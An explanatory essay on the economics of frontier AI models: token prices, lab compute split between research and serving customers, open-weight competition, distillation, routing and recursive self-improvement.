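# Is demand for frontier AI unlimited, or will the labs use the frontier themselves?

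## The question and the terms it depends on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. People in the field call these companies labs. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. A lab can sell access to such a model or use it for the research that leads to the next one. Both uses need the same scarce, specialised chips, so the more chips a lab uses to serve customers, the fewer it has for research.

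The question is whether buyers will keep paying for the best model when a much cheaper one does most of their work well enough, and whether the labs will come to value their own research above their sales. People tend to argue about both in slogans ("demand is unlimited", "the labs will keep the frontier for themselves"), but each slogan combines several claims that can be true or false independently.

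### What a lab sells

Labs sell access to their models in two main ways. A subscription lets a person or an organisation use the model through an app. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send text to the model and receive text back, and the lab charges by the volume of text. Anthropic sells its most capable generally available model both ways, and also through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

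The unit of volume is the token. In English, a token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Labs charge one rate for input tokens, which the customer supplies, and a higher rate for output tokens, which the model generates. Many models also generate reasoning tokens for intermediate work, which the customer doesn't see in the answer but pays for at the output rate. A model with a low price per token can therefore cost a lot to use if it needs many more tokens to finish a task.

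Even so, list prices differ greatly. The table shows late-2026 prices for five models and what each would charge for a job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000. The figures come from Anthropic, OpenAI, the software developer Simon Willison (2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and the technology reporter Carl Franzen (2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

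| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $10.00 | $50.00 | $15.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 | $12.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.21 |

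Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese companies, and their two models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run the model, so other firms can sell it in competition with its developer. On 8 October 2026, the comparison site ModelIndex listed 31 suppliers of the DeepSeek model in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Morph charged about 42 cents per million output tokens, and InferenceNet charged 30. A commodity model is a cheaper model that several suppliers offer at similar quality and that competes mainly on price.

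The gap in ability is much narrower than the gap in price. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

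A buyer who chooses Fable 5.2 over Kimi pays four times as much per token for a lead of about three months. Whether the lead is worth the price depends on the work. Anthropic recommends that customers start with its cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday coding and office tasks.

### What a lab does with its computing power

The industry measures computing power, or compute, by the electricity the chips draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (1 gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

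Labs use part of this capacity to serve customers. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it brings in revenue when customers pay for the output. Most of the remaining capacity is research compute, which includes the final training run for each model a lab releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, compared with 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The estimates have wide error bars. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that the companies never released. A lab's demand for research compute therefore depends more on how many ideas it wants to test than on how many models it launches.

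Labs also run their own agents, which are models that work through a long task by writing code, running it and checking the result. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab that built it, before or instead of public release. This use complicates the accounting, because an agent that runs an experiment for Anthropic performs inference that no customer pays for. Training involves inference too. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task many times and the lab trains it on how well the attempts turned out.

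In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, divided a typical lab's compute into 50% research, 10% development of the models themselves and 40% inference. He expects most compute in future to go to running models as part of training rather than serving customers. If he is right, a rise in total inference would be poor evidence that customers were buying more.

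### What "unlimited demand" could mean

One version of the claim is that demand is elastic, meaning that the quantity bought rises strongly as the price falls. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which quantity rises when price falls by one percent, other things equal. A price cut raises total spending if elasticity is above one and lowers it if elasticity is below one. If elasticity is a constant 2, halving the price of a token quadruples the number of tokens bought and doubles total spending. If it is a constant 0.5, the same price cut raises the quantity by about 41% and lowers total spending by about 29%.

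Others mean that demand for quality is unlimited, with buyers paying more for each gain in what the model can do. Nathan Lambert makes this claim about coding agents in the newsletter Interconnects, predicting that people who rely on them "will always pay more for the best". Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for the early-2026 tools.

The investor's version is that a lab can sell every unit of computing power it brings online at a profit. The usual measure compares revenue per megawatt with the yearly cost of renting that megawatt. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel put the cost at $10 million to $15 million and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million. But those revenue figures are averages over capacity already in use, and the claim is about the next megawatt, whose buyer may be willing to pay less.

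A hypothetical example shows that each claim can hold without the other two. A lab rents capacity at $12 million per megawatt a year and sells the output of ten megawatts at $20 million per megawatt.

- **Only elasticity holds.** The customers are bargain hunters. When the lab halves its price to $10 million, sales jump from ten megawatts' worth to forty. The lab now loses $2 million on every megawatt, and these customers would pay nothing extra for a better model.
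- **Only the quality claim holds.** The customers are ten law firms with a fixed amount of work. They would pay $30 million for a better model and $45 million for a better one still. A price cut sells them nothing more, and an eleventh megawatt would stand idle.
- **Only the capacity claim holds.** Fifteen firms with fixed workloads will each pay $20 million for any competent model and no more for an excellent one. A chip shortage limits the lab to twelve megawatts this year. Every megawatt sells at a profit of $8 million, although neither a lower price nor a better model would raise the lab's revenue.

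In the last case, the claim holds only because of the shortage and would fail at the sixteenth megawatt. So while chips remain scarce, full data centres are weak evidence about the size of demand. Lambert writes in Interconnects that limited supply and investor subsidies for tokens will shape both prices and demand in the near term.

### What it could mean for labs to use the frontier themselves

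The claim about the labs is just as imprecise. It may mean that research takes a growing share of compute, but customers can still get more compute as their share falls. A lab that has two gigawatts and gives 40% of them to customers serves them with 0.8 gigawatts. If it grows to six gigawatts and cuts their share to 30%, it serves them with 1.8 gigawatts, more than twice as much.

Labs using the frontier themselves may also mean that the best model reaches the public late or never. Access can also be partly restricted. Anyone can subscribe to Claude Fable 5.2, but its safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models, and security teams must apply to Anthropic to use the advanced cyber capabilities of a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Lambert expects labs to put their best models in their own products before offering them through the API, partly to prevent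 distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs.

A lab can also hold a model back without using it much itself. Before OpenAI put Astra on sale, Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had not deployed the model widely even among its own staff. During that period, nobody inside or outside OpenAI was getting much use out of it.

Finally, a lab may use the model to make its own products and sell those instead of the tokens. The temptation is clear if, as Patel claims, the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic earns in profit on selling them. A lab that took up trading or drug design would still earn revenue from its compute, but it would compete with its former customers. This could happen without any change in the share of compute that goes to research.

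### Assisted research and the closed loop

The strongest reason for a lab to favour its own work is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) presents this passage alongside the current debate. Improvement becomes recursive when its results feed into the next round. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) gives the example of a coding agent in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. An agent that fixes more bugs has improved, but the process begins to become recursive when the agent changes its own tools so that its next round of changes goes faster.

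Writers differ on how much autonomy the term requires. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved systems then help further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and adds, "We are not there yet." Neither definition requires a single program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research arrangement spread across agents, people, automated tests and machines.

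The commercially important difference is between AI that speeds up human researchers and a research loop that runs without them. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 falls close to the boundary. The company gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. This was still assisted research, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

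If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports that it has already run into it, because human review of code has become a bottleneck. In a closed loop, people no longer limit the speed of progress, which depends instead on compute and how efficiently the systems use it. Extra chips would then directly produce extra research, so whether the loop is closed affects how much a lab would give up by serving customers.

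A self-improvement loop can be nearly closed with many people still in it, provided they check and absorb the AI's contributions quickly, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). The paper models the whole research organisation, people included, as one system, and focuses on how much of each gain in capability survives review, experiments and other bottlenecks to raise later productivity. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds that self-training works where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and degrades elsewhere. OpenAI says it reached an automated "research intern" in September 2026 and is aiming for a fully automated researcher by March 2028, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports.

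### Three positions

The first position is that demand for the best models has no near limit, because each advance opens up work valuable enough to pay for it. The second is that most buyers will settle for cheaper models once those can do the job. The third is that labs will increasingly keep their best models for their own use, because research will be worth more to them than sales.

Informed people combine these positions. Lambert expects users of coding agents to keep paying for the best, and in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) he also expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation. Patel expects revenue per megawatt to keep rising while the customers' share of compute keeps falling. Both can happen because customers can fund the research. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described a lab that spends $10 on inference, takes in $50 and puts the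 profit into training. The second and third positions are harder to reconcile. If buyers stop paying a premium for the frontier, a lab has less reason to serve them, but it also loses the income that pays for its research and must persuade investors to make up the difference.

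## The case that demand for the best models has no near limit

Dylan Patel argued for this position in April 2026, in an interview with the podcast host Patrick O'Shaughnessy that Versolexis transcribed. He said businesses have little use for a model of last year's quality, however cheap, because "the frontier lets them create the economically valuable things". Patel also said he would keep paying for Opus, then Anthropic's best model on general sale, if its price doubled, and he expected most other users to do the same. Colossus, the podcast's publisher, went further in its show notes, calling the frontier model "the only model anyone wants" and willingness to pay for it "nearly unbounded". Patel's claim is narrower, since he expects rising prices to drive away customers who earn little from the tokens they buy.

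Patel's main evidence is his own company, SemiAnalysis, which spent tens of thousands of dollars on AI in 2025. By April 2026 it was spending on Claude at a rate of $7 million a year, compared with about $25 million on salaries, and Patel thought the Claude bill might overtake salaries by December. In May, *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) put the peak rate at $10.95 million a year. That figure projects a busy stretch of $30,000 a day over a full year, and the company has not actually paid that much.

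Patel gave examples of what the money bought. One employee used a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens to build software that identifies the materials in microscope images of chips. At Intel, where the employee used to work, a whole team did that job. Another employee spent about $6,000 a day and within three weeks had mapped every American power plant and major transmission line. Energy traders preferred the map to the product of a firm with 100 staff and a ten-year head start, although Patel admits that the map is less robust.

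These are one company's stories about itself, but they explain why Patel did not economise. SemiAnalysis sells information, its rivals can buy the same tools, and Patel expects any product that stops improving to become a commodity. Such a firm pays for the best model because a competitor might have it when the firm does not, and it has to keep paying even after everyone has caught up. The same competition lowers the price of what the firm sells, which eventually limits what it can spend.

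SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells data, consulting and forecasts of token demand to investors and to companies in the AI supply chain, and that business benefits when people believe demand is enormous. This is a reason to be careful with the forecasts, though not to doubt the spending figures.

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert bases a prediction about coding agents on how much more their users get done. Lambert compares these users to iPhone buyers, who could buy a cheaper phone but would then put up with small annoyances every day. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for the agents, or $24,000 a year, which an engineer earning $200,000 would recoup by saving 12% of their time. If models stop getting noticeably smarter, Lambert thinks labs can still charge for speed and efficiency. But Lambert also suspects that many companies are pushing agents on staff who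 get very little from them, and expects the whole market around open models to become larger than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Why a small gain in quality can command a large premium

On a long task, a barely noticeable difference in quality at each step can decide the outcome. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A model that is right 99.5% of the time finishes it about 61% of the time. On a ten-step task, the same models would succeed about 90% and 95% of the time.

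Now suppose a run costs $2 on the cheaper model and $10 on the better one. The better model costs $8 more per run and avoids 24 failures in every 100 runs. It is worth the extra money if a failure costs more than $8 divided by 0.24, or about $33, which is 20 minutes of work for someone whose time costs $100 an hour. The table adds the price of a run to the average loss from failures.

| Cost of one failure | Average total per run, cheaper model | Average total per run, better model |
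|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8 | $14 |
| $33 | $23 | $23 |
| $200 | $129 | $89 |
| $1,000 | $636 | $404 |

When a failure costs $200, the better model is worth buying at up to $50 a run, 25 times the cheaper model's price.

The result changes when software can check the output for free, because a failed run then costs only the price of another attempt. The cheaper model needs 2.7 attempts on average, for a total of about $5.50, and the better model needs 1.7, for about $16.50. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes also narrow the gap. The premium therefore makes the most sense where errors go unnoticed until someone has relied on the work.

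In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dwarkesh Patel wondered whether more expensive chips would also push buyers towards the best models. Economists have observed that adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a mediocre one pushes buyers towards the good one, which is called the Alchian-Allen effect. If a good apple costs $2, a mediocre one costs $1, and a tariff adds $1 to each, the good apple goes from twice the price of the mediocre one to one and a half times.

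Dylan Patel agreed, but his example does not support the idea. In it, an hour on a chip produces one million tokens of Opus or two million of Sonnet, Anthropic's cheaper model, and the price of the hour rises from $2 to $3. A million Opus tokens then cost $3 to produce and a million Sonnet tokens $1.50, so Opus still costs twice as much. The effect requires a cost that is the same for either model, and staff time is a better candidate than chips. If an employee spends $20 worth of time setting up and checking each task, models that cost $2 and $10 per task bring the totals to $22 and $30.

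Customers' purchases give some support to the claim about quality. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds in November 2025, and Nishball and colleagues estimate that its average revenue per token still rose because most of the volume moved from Sonnet to Opus. Buyers evidently prefer the better model when it costs only modestly more, but that doesn't mean they will pay any price, since much of that volume had stayed with Sonnet when Opus cost three times its new price. Nishball and colleagues also write that SemiAnalysis would pay 30 times the Opus rate for a fast version of Mythos, or $150 per million input tokens and $750 per million output tokens, though nobody had offered it that option.

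List prices can exaggerate the premium for the best models. Dylan Patel told O'Shaughnessy that Mythos cost less than Opus 4.6 on most tasks, even though its price per token was at least five times as high, because it used far fewer tokens.

### What a megawatt earns

If buyers pay for quality, a lab with a better model should earn more from the same hardware. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel gave a figure of $50 million a year per megawatt for Anthropic, against $10 million to $15 million for the compute. That figure is a high point, and later in the conversation he took $30 million to $40 million as the labs' present level. Even that is much better than in the days of GPT-4, when by his account OpenAI lost money on the tokens it sold.

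According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, which draws on the company's listing documents, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or 1.72 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure. That spending includes research. If 40% of it went on serving customers, which is Dylan Patel's figure for a typical lab, each dollar spent on serving brought in about $4.30. This rough estimate falls within the range of $3.30 to $5 that Patel's own numbers imply.

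More capacity still brought in more money than it cost, but the next megawatt looks less lucrative than the average one. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by about $4.3 billion. If 40% of that added spending again went to serving, each additional dollar spent on serving came with about $3.10 of additional revenue. The return was higher if Anthropic put more of the new capacity into research. Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, and estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million.

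Revenue per megawatt is also an imperfect measure of what buyers will pay for quality. Nishball and colleagues attribute the growth in Anthropic's margins so far to lower costs, because new chips and better software produce far more tokens from the same power. Dylan Patel says anyone can rent a rack of chips, download Moonshot's open-weight Kimi model and take in more than the rack costs. Measuring the premium for a frontier model therefore requires comparing Anthropic's earnings per megawatt with those of a company selling Kimi, but Patel gives no figure for the Kimi seller.

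He also told O'Shaughnessy that the second-best lab, and probably the third-best, would sell out of tokens, though at lower margins than the leader. That implies that customers who cannot get the best model will buy the next best, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want only the best.

Owners of hardware have noticed how much the labs earn from it. Most companies that build data centres need a signed customer before they can borrow the money, so they sell their capacity early and cheaply. SpaceX built first and then, according to Dylan Patel, sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. If others can do the same, the labs would keep less of the proceeds even if demand is as strong as Patel believes.

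### The labour market as a ceiling

For work that people already do, buyers will not pay a model much more than they would pay a person, which limits revenue per megawatt. Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a gigawatt could run the equivalent of roughly a million white-collar workers, each worth $100,000 a year. That comes to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or $100 million per megawatt, twice Anthropic's best figure. He found the answer "surprisingly low" and guessed that full automation would bring in several times as much.

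Both inputs are guesses, and they are hard to reconcile with the revenue figures. If they are right, Anthropic at its peak was already earning half a salary for every worker its hardware could replace, with models that Dwarkesh Patel considers far from able to do a whole white-collar job. Either a gigawatt does more work than a million people, or customers have started with tasks worth much more than $100,000 a year.

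Dylan Patel replied that a million new software engineers would push down engineers' pay. Suppose 50 million people do this kind of work for $100,000 each, and the labs reach 100 gigawatts, which he calls a very aggressive goal for 2028. At a million workers per gigawatt, the supply of labour would triple.

If the elasticity of demand for the work is one, pay falls to a third of its old level, about $33,000, and the ceiling drops to $33 million per megawatt. If the elasticity is two, pay falls to about $58,000 and the ceiling to $58 million. More efficient chips would run more workers per megawatt, which would lower pay further, but each megawatt would also produce more work to sell.

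Labs do not collect the whole value either. According to Dylan Patel, most of it has gone to users so far, such as Jane Street through trading and Meta through better advertising algorithms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid, up from $112 billion the year before. Most of those tools are free or nearly free, so the estimate is a poor guide to what businesses keep. If labs kept 40% of the $58 million ceiling, they would earn about $23 million per megawatt, which would cover compute at today's usual cost but not at SpaceX's lowest price.

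The ceiling is well above present costs but falls as the labs grow. It applies only to work that people already do, while those who expect demand to keep growing base much of their case on work that nobody does yet.

### New abilities and new markets

SemiAnalysis had employed energy analysts for about a year without breaking into the market for energy data, and the map of the power grid gave it a product to show. The money it spent on tokens to make the map did not replace an existing salary. Dylan Patel thinks demand generally grows this way. He expects a model as good as the one he used in April 2026 to cost a hundredth as much within a year, which would cut his $7 million bill to $70,000. He calls this irrelevant, because by then he will be using a much better model for things the old one could not do.

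In the *Deep dive* episode, he roughly estimated that customers would have spent at most perhaps a few billion or tens of billions of dollars a year on GPT-4 tokens. He thought the maximum for the much better GPT-5.4 was probably above $100 billion a year. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, he argues that inference will become a bigger market than oil.

The rental price of older chips is Dylan Patel's best evidence. An Nvidia H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and a customer might have paid $2 an hour for it in 2024. Newer chips do the same work more cheaply, so the rent could have fallen to about $1 by 2026. Instead, some labs signed contracts of two to three years at up to $2.40. Patel thinks this is because the same chip can now produce more tokens, from a model worth more to customers. He adds that the old chips have kept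 their value only because new ones are scarce.

Lambert makes the same argument from the labs' side. Labs can open large new markets by making models smarter, and can keep existing markets, possibly at thinner margins, by making a given level of intelligence cheaper. A lab that does neither will see its income shrink.

If the price of a given quality falls a hundredfold in a year, customers must buy a hundred times as much of it to keep spending level. Nearly all of a lab's revenue next year would then have to come from models better than this year's. Sacra estimates that Anthropic was selling at a rate of $80 billion a year in October 2026, so it already needs a great deal of new work for those models to do. Labs must also be free to sell their new models, and Dylan Patel thinks revenue per megawatt could stall or fall if safety concerns and regulation keep the best ones off the market.

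### From one enthusiastic firm to the economy

SemiAnalysis has about 90 employees, by Dylan Patel's count at Sequoia Capital, so its $7 million a year came to roughly $78,000 per person. Few companies spend nearly that much. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed American executives in March 2026 and found that more than half expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI that year, including hardware, training and technical support. The top tenth of firms expected to spend at least $2,800. Firms in professional and business services planned to spend an average of $3,470 per employee, and manufacturers just under $900.

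The gap reflects what companies do as well as how keen they are to use AI. A research firm can turn tokens into code, charts and data sets and sell the result, while a manufacturer still has to make the goods. SemiAnalysis also sets no limits on how much AI its staff use, and its top performers are its heaviest users.

Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke to more than 50 corporate customers for *TokenBudgeting* and reported that most of them cap AI use. A large aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 per employee a month and switched off Opus 4.8, and a travel technology company made Sonnet the default in place of Opus. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Ramp considered the best model on the market, accounted for only 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in its first month.

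Huang and colleagues reply that the typical firm hardly matters to the labs yet. They estimate that the top tenth of customers provide most of the revenue and are unlikely to cut back in 2026, and they see low spending by other firms as room to grow. Anthropic's accounts support that revenue estimate. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of its revenue, and the five largest supplied about a quarter.

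So the labs can grow very fast without winning over the median company. But demand this concentrated depends on a few thousand buyers, and Huang and colleagues note that many of the heavy spenders are venture-backed AI companies whose products run on the labs' models. Some of the apparent demand for frontier models is therefore investors' money passing through start-ups. Ordinary firms' low spending leaves room for growth only if those firms eventually find uses like those at SemiAnalysis, and low spending alone is not evidence that they will.

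The labs depend just as heavily on one kind of product. Huang and colleagues believe coding accounts for more than 70% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. Programmers can run a model's work and see at once whether it fails, so they can judge which model is better and whether the difference is worth the money. A mistake in a legal memo or a market forecast may cost more and take months to appear. Better models should therefore be worth more for that work, but buyers will find it harder to tell which models are better. Huang and colleagues expect cybersecurity to grow even faster than coding did if Anthropic makes Mythos available again, and they expect general office work to follow.

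## The case that most buyers settle for cheaper models

A buyer has little reason to pay five times as much for a model if they can't tell that it writes better legal memos, or if they can tell but have no use for the improvement. Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, based his theory of why leading companies fail on customers who already have more quality than they need.

### Overshooting

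*Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, a chapter of Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, reports that engineers in several industries improved their products faster than "the market has needed or was able to absorb". Christensen called this performance oversupply, and other writers call it overshooting. Oversupply gives a cheaper technology the chance to "invade established markets from below". Once the cheaper product is good enough, customers choose by price or convenience rather than extra performance.

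Christensen's best-known example is the disk drive, described in Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014). Between 1975 and 1990, the standard drive shrank in steps from 14 inches to 2.5. The new drives were usually cheaper, simpler and smaller, but performed worse at first. They attracted new customers, improved, and then took the older drives' market.

Customers' needs vary, as *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* points out, though diagrams of the theory usually draw them as a single line that the leading product eventually crosses. A model that is more than good enough for sorting invoices may be nowhere near good enough for designing a drug. So AI models have certainly overshot some buyers' needs, and what matters to the labs is how much the remaining buyers will spend.

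The comparison with disk drives is also imperfect because the leading labs sell cheap models themselves. A customer who moves from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Sol still pays OpenAI, though only a fifth as much per token.

### How a frontier ability becomes cheap

New models keep lowering the price of what older ones could do. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models, that the price of a given quality falls by about 70% a year. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so the fall comes from new models that do the same work for less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the lowest price for a model in GPT-4's class fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or 66% a year.

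Epoch AI had earlier measured much faster price declines, between ninefold and 900-fold a year depending on the test. It tracked the price of reaching a set score on a single test, so the price could come from a model that does well on that test but poorly at other work. The choice of figure matters to the argument about demand. Dylan Patel expected the quality behind his $7 million bill to cost a hundredth as much, or $70,000, within a year. If the price fell by 70% a year, it would cost $2.1 million.

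Distillation, which uses a strong model to train a cheaper one, speeds up the decline. The strong model can supply answers for the cheaper model to train on, write practice tasks, or grade the cheaper model's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

Anthropic accused its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

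It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to a particular model. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some credited the technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

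Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut a developer's compute needs several-fold. That would narrow the roughly tenfold compute gap between the leading labs and many of their Chinese and open-weight competitors, but probably not close it.

Small copies also lose more ability on some tasks than on others. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. A model distilled from R1, with about a fifth as many active parameters, scored 92.8% on the mathematics problems but only 49.1% on the science questions.

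Open-weight releases limit what the labs can charge. The analyst Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". If the cheaper choice for the earlier 100-step task is a $2 open model, a buyer who loses $200 from each failure would pay up to $50 a run for the better model.

Suppose a new open model, still at $2, gets 99.25% of steps right and finishes 47% of its runs, compared with 61% for the better model. The better model is now worth at most $29. A lab that was charging $50 has to cut its price by about 40% to keep the customer, and if it does so in time, the open model gains no share.

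Some suppliers of open models don't need to earn money from them. Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and three days later gave away the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July at prices well below those of the leading American models, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) asked how long American labs could keep charging top prices.

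### How far behind the open models are

The ceiling is lower when open models are closer to the frontier. In the most recent measurement, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged the frontier by 93 days on 3 December. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. Kimi scored 337, about the level of Claude Fable 5.1, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

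The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The lag was longer for buyers who wanted an American model, since Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Most other measurements from the second half of 2026 give longer lags. They come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Mozilla, the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models.

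| Source | Date | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Combined index of many tests | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August | Agent work, such as coding and web research | 4.8–6 months |
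| CAISI | July | Mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity | About 6 months |

Part of the difference comes from whether developers could see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In CAISI's results, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test that required models to rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

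Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better product and largely to the limits of benchmarks. The practical lag for unfamiliar work is therefore probably closer to six months, or even longer, than to three.

Analysts also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months, a new open model revives the claim that the gap has never been smaller. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that open models have caught up twice as fast in each successive era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and about five to six months to match the first leading models of the agent era.

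But this measures how long open models take to reach the first closed model of each era, and the labs have usually released better models by then. Lambert expects the gap to grow. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he writes that many improvements in the best closed models don't show up on public benchmarks.

### Routing and the cost of switching

A company can use several models through a router, which is software that sends each task to the cheapest model likely to do it well. Patience reports that Google's new Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job based on quality and cost, and that Microsoft has released a small model, Microsoft-Decision-1, to do the routing. Patience argues that whoever makes this choice for a business owns the relationship with the customer.

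A long reading job that costs $12 on Claude Fable 5.2 costs 21 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If a customer's router can send 80% of such jobs to DeepSeek, the average cost per job falls to $2.57. Anthropic loses 80% of its revenue from the customer but still collects 93% of what the customer spends.

Mistakes can cancel the saving of $9.43 a job. If the router sends DeepSeek one job in 20 that only Fable could have done, and each failure costs $200, mistakes add an average of $10 per job. The customer would have been better off using Fable for everything. Routing therefore works best where software can check the result cheaply and send failures to the stronger model.

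Buyers on OpenRouter can switch models by editing a single string of text. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue there halves within 12 weeks of its launch period. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price competition explained almost none of the loss, so these buyers were moving to better models rather than trading down.

A frontier model's share of tokens halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, while in translation it didn't decline. This roughly fits the idea of overshooting, since a buyer whose translations are already good enough gains little from the next release. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch, and large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data.

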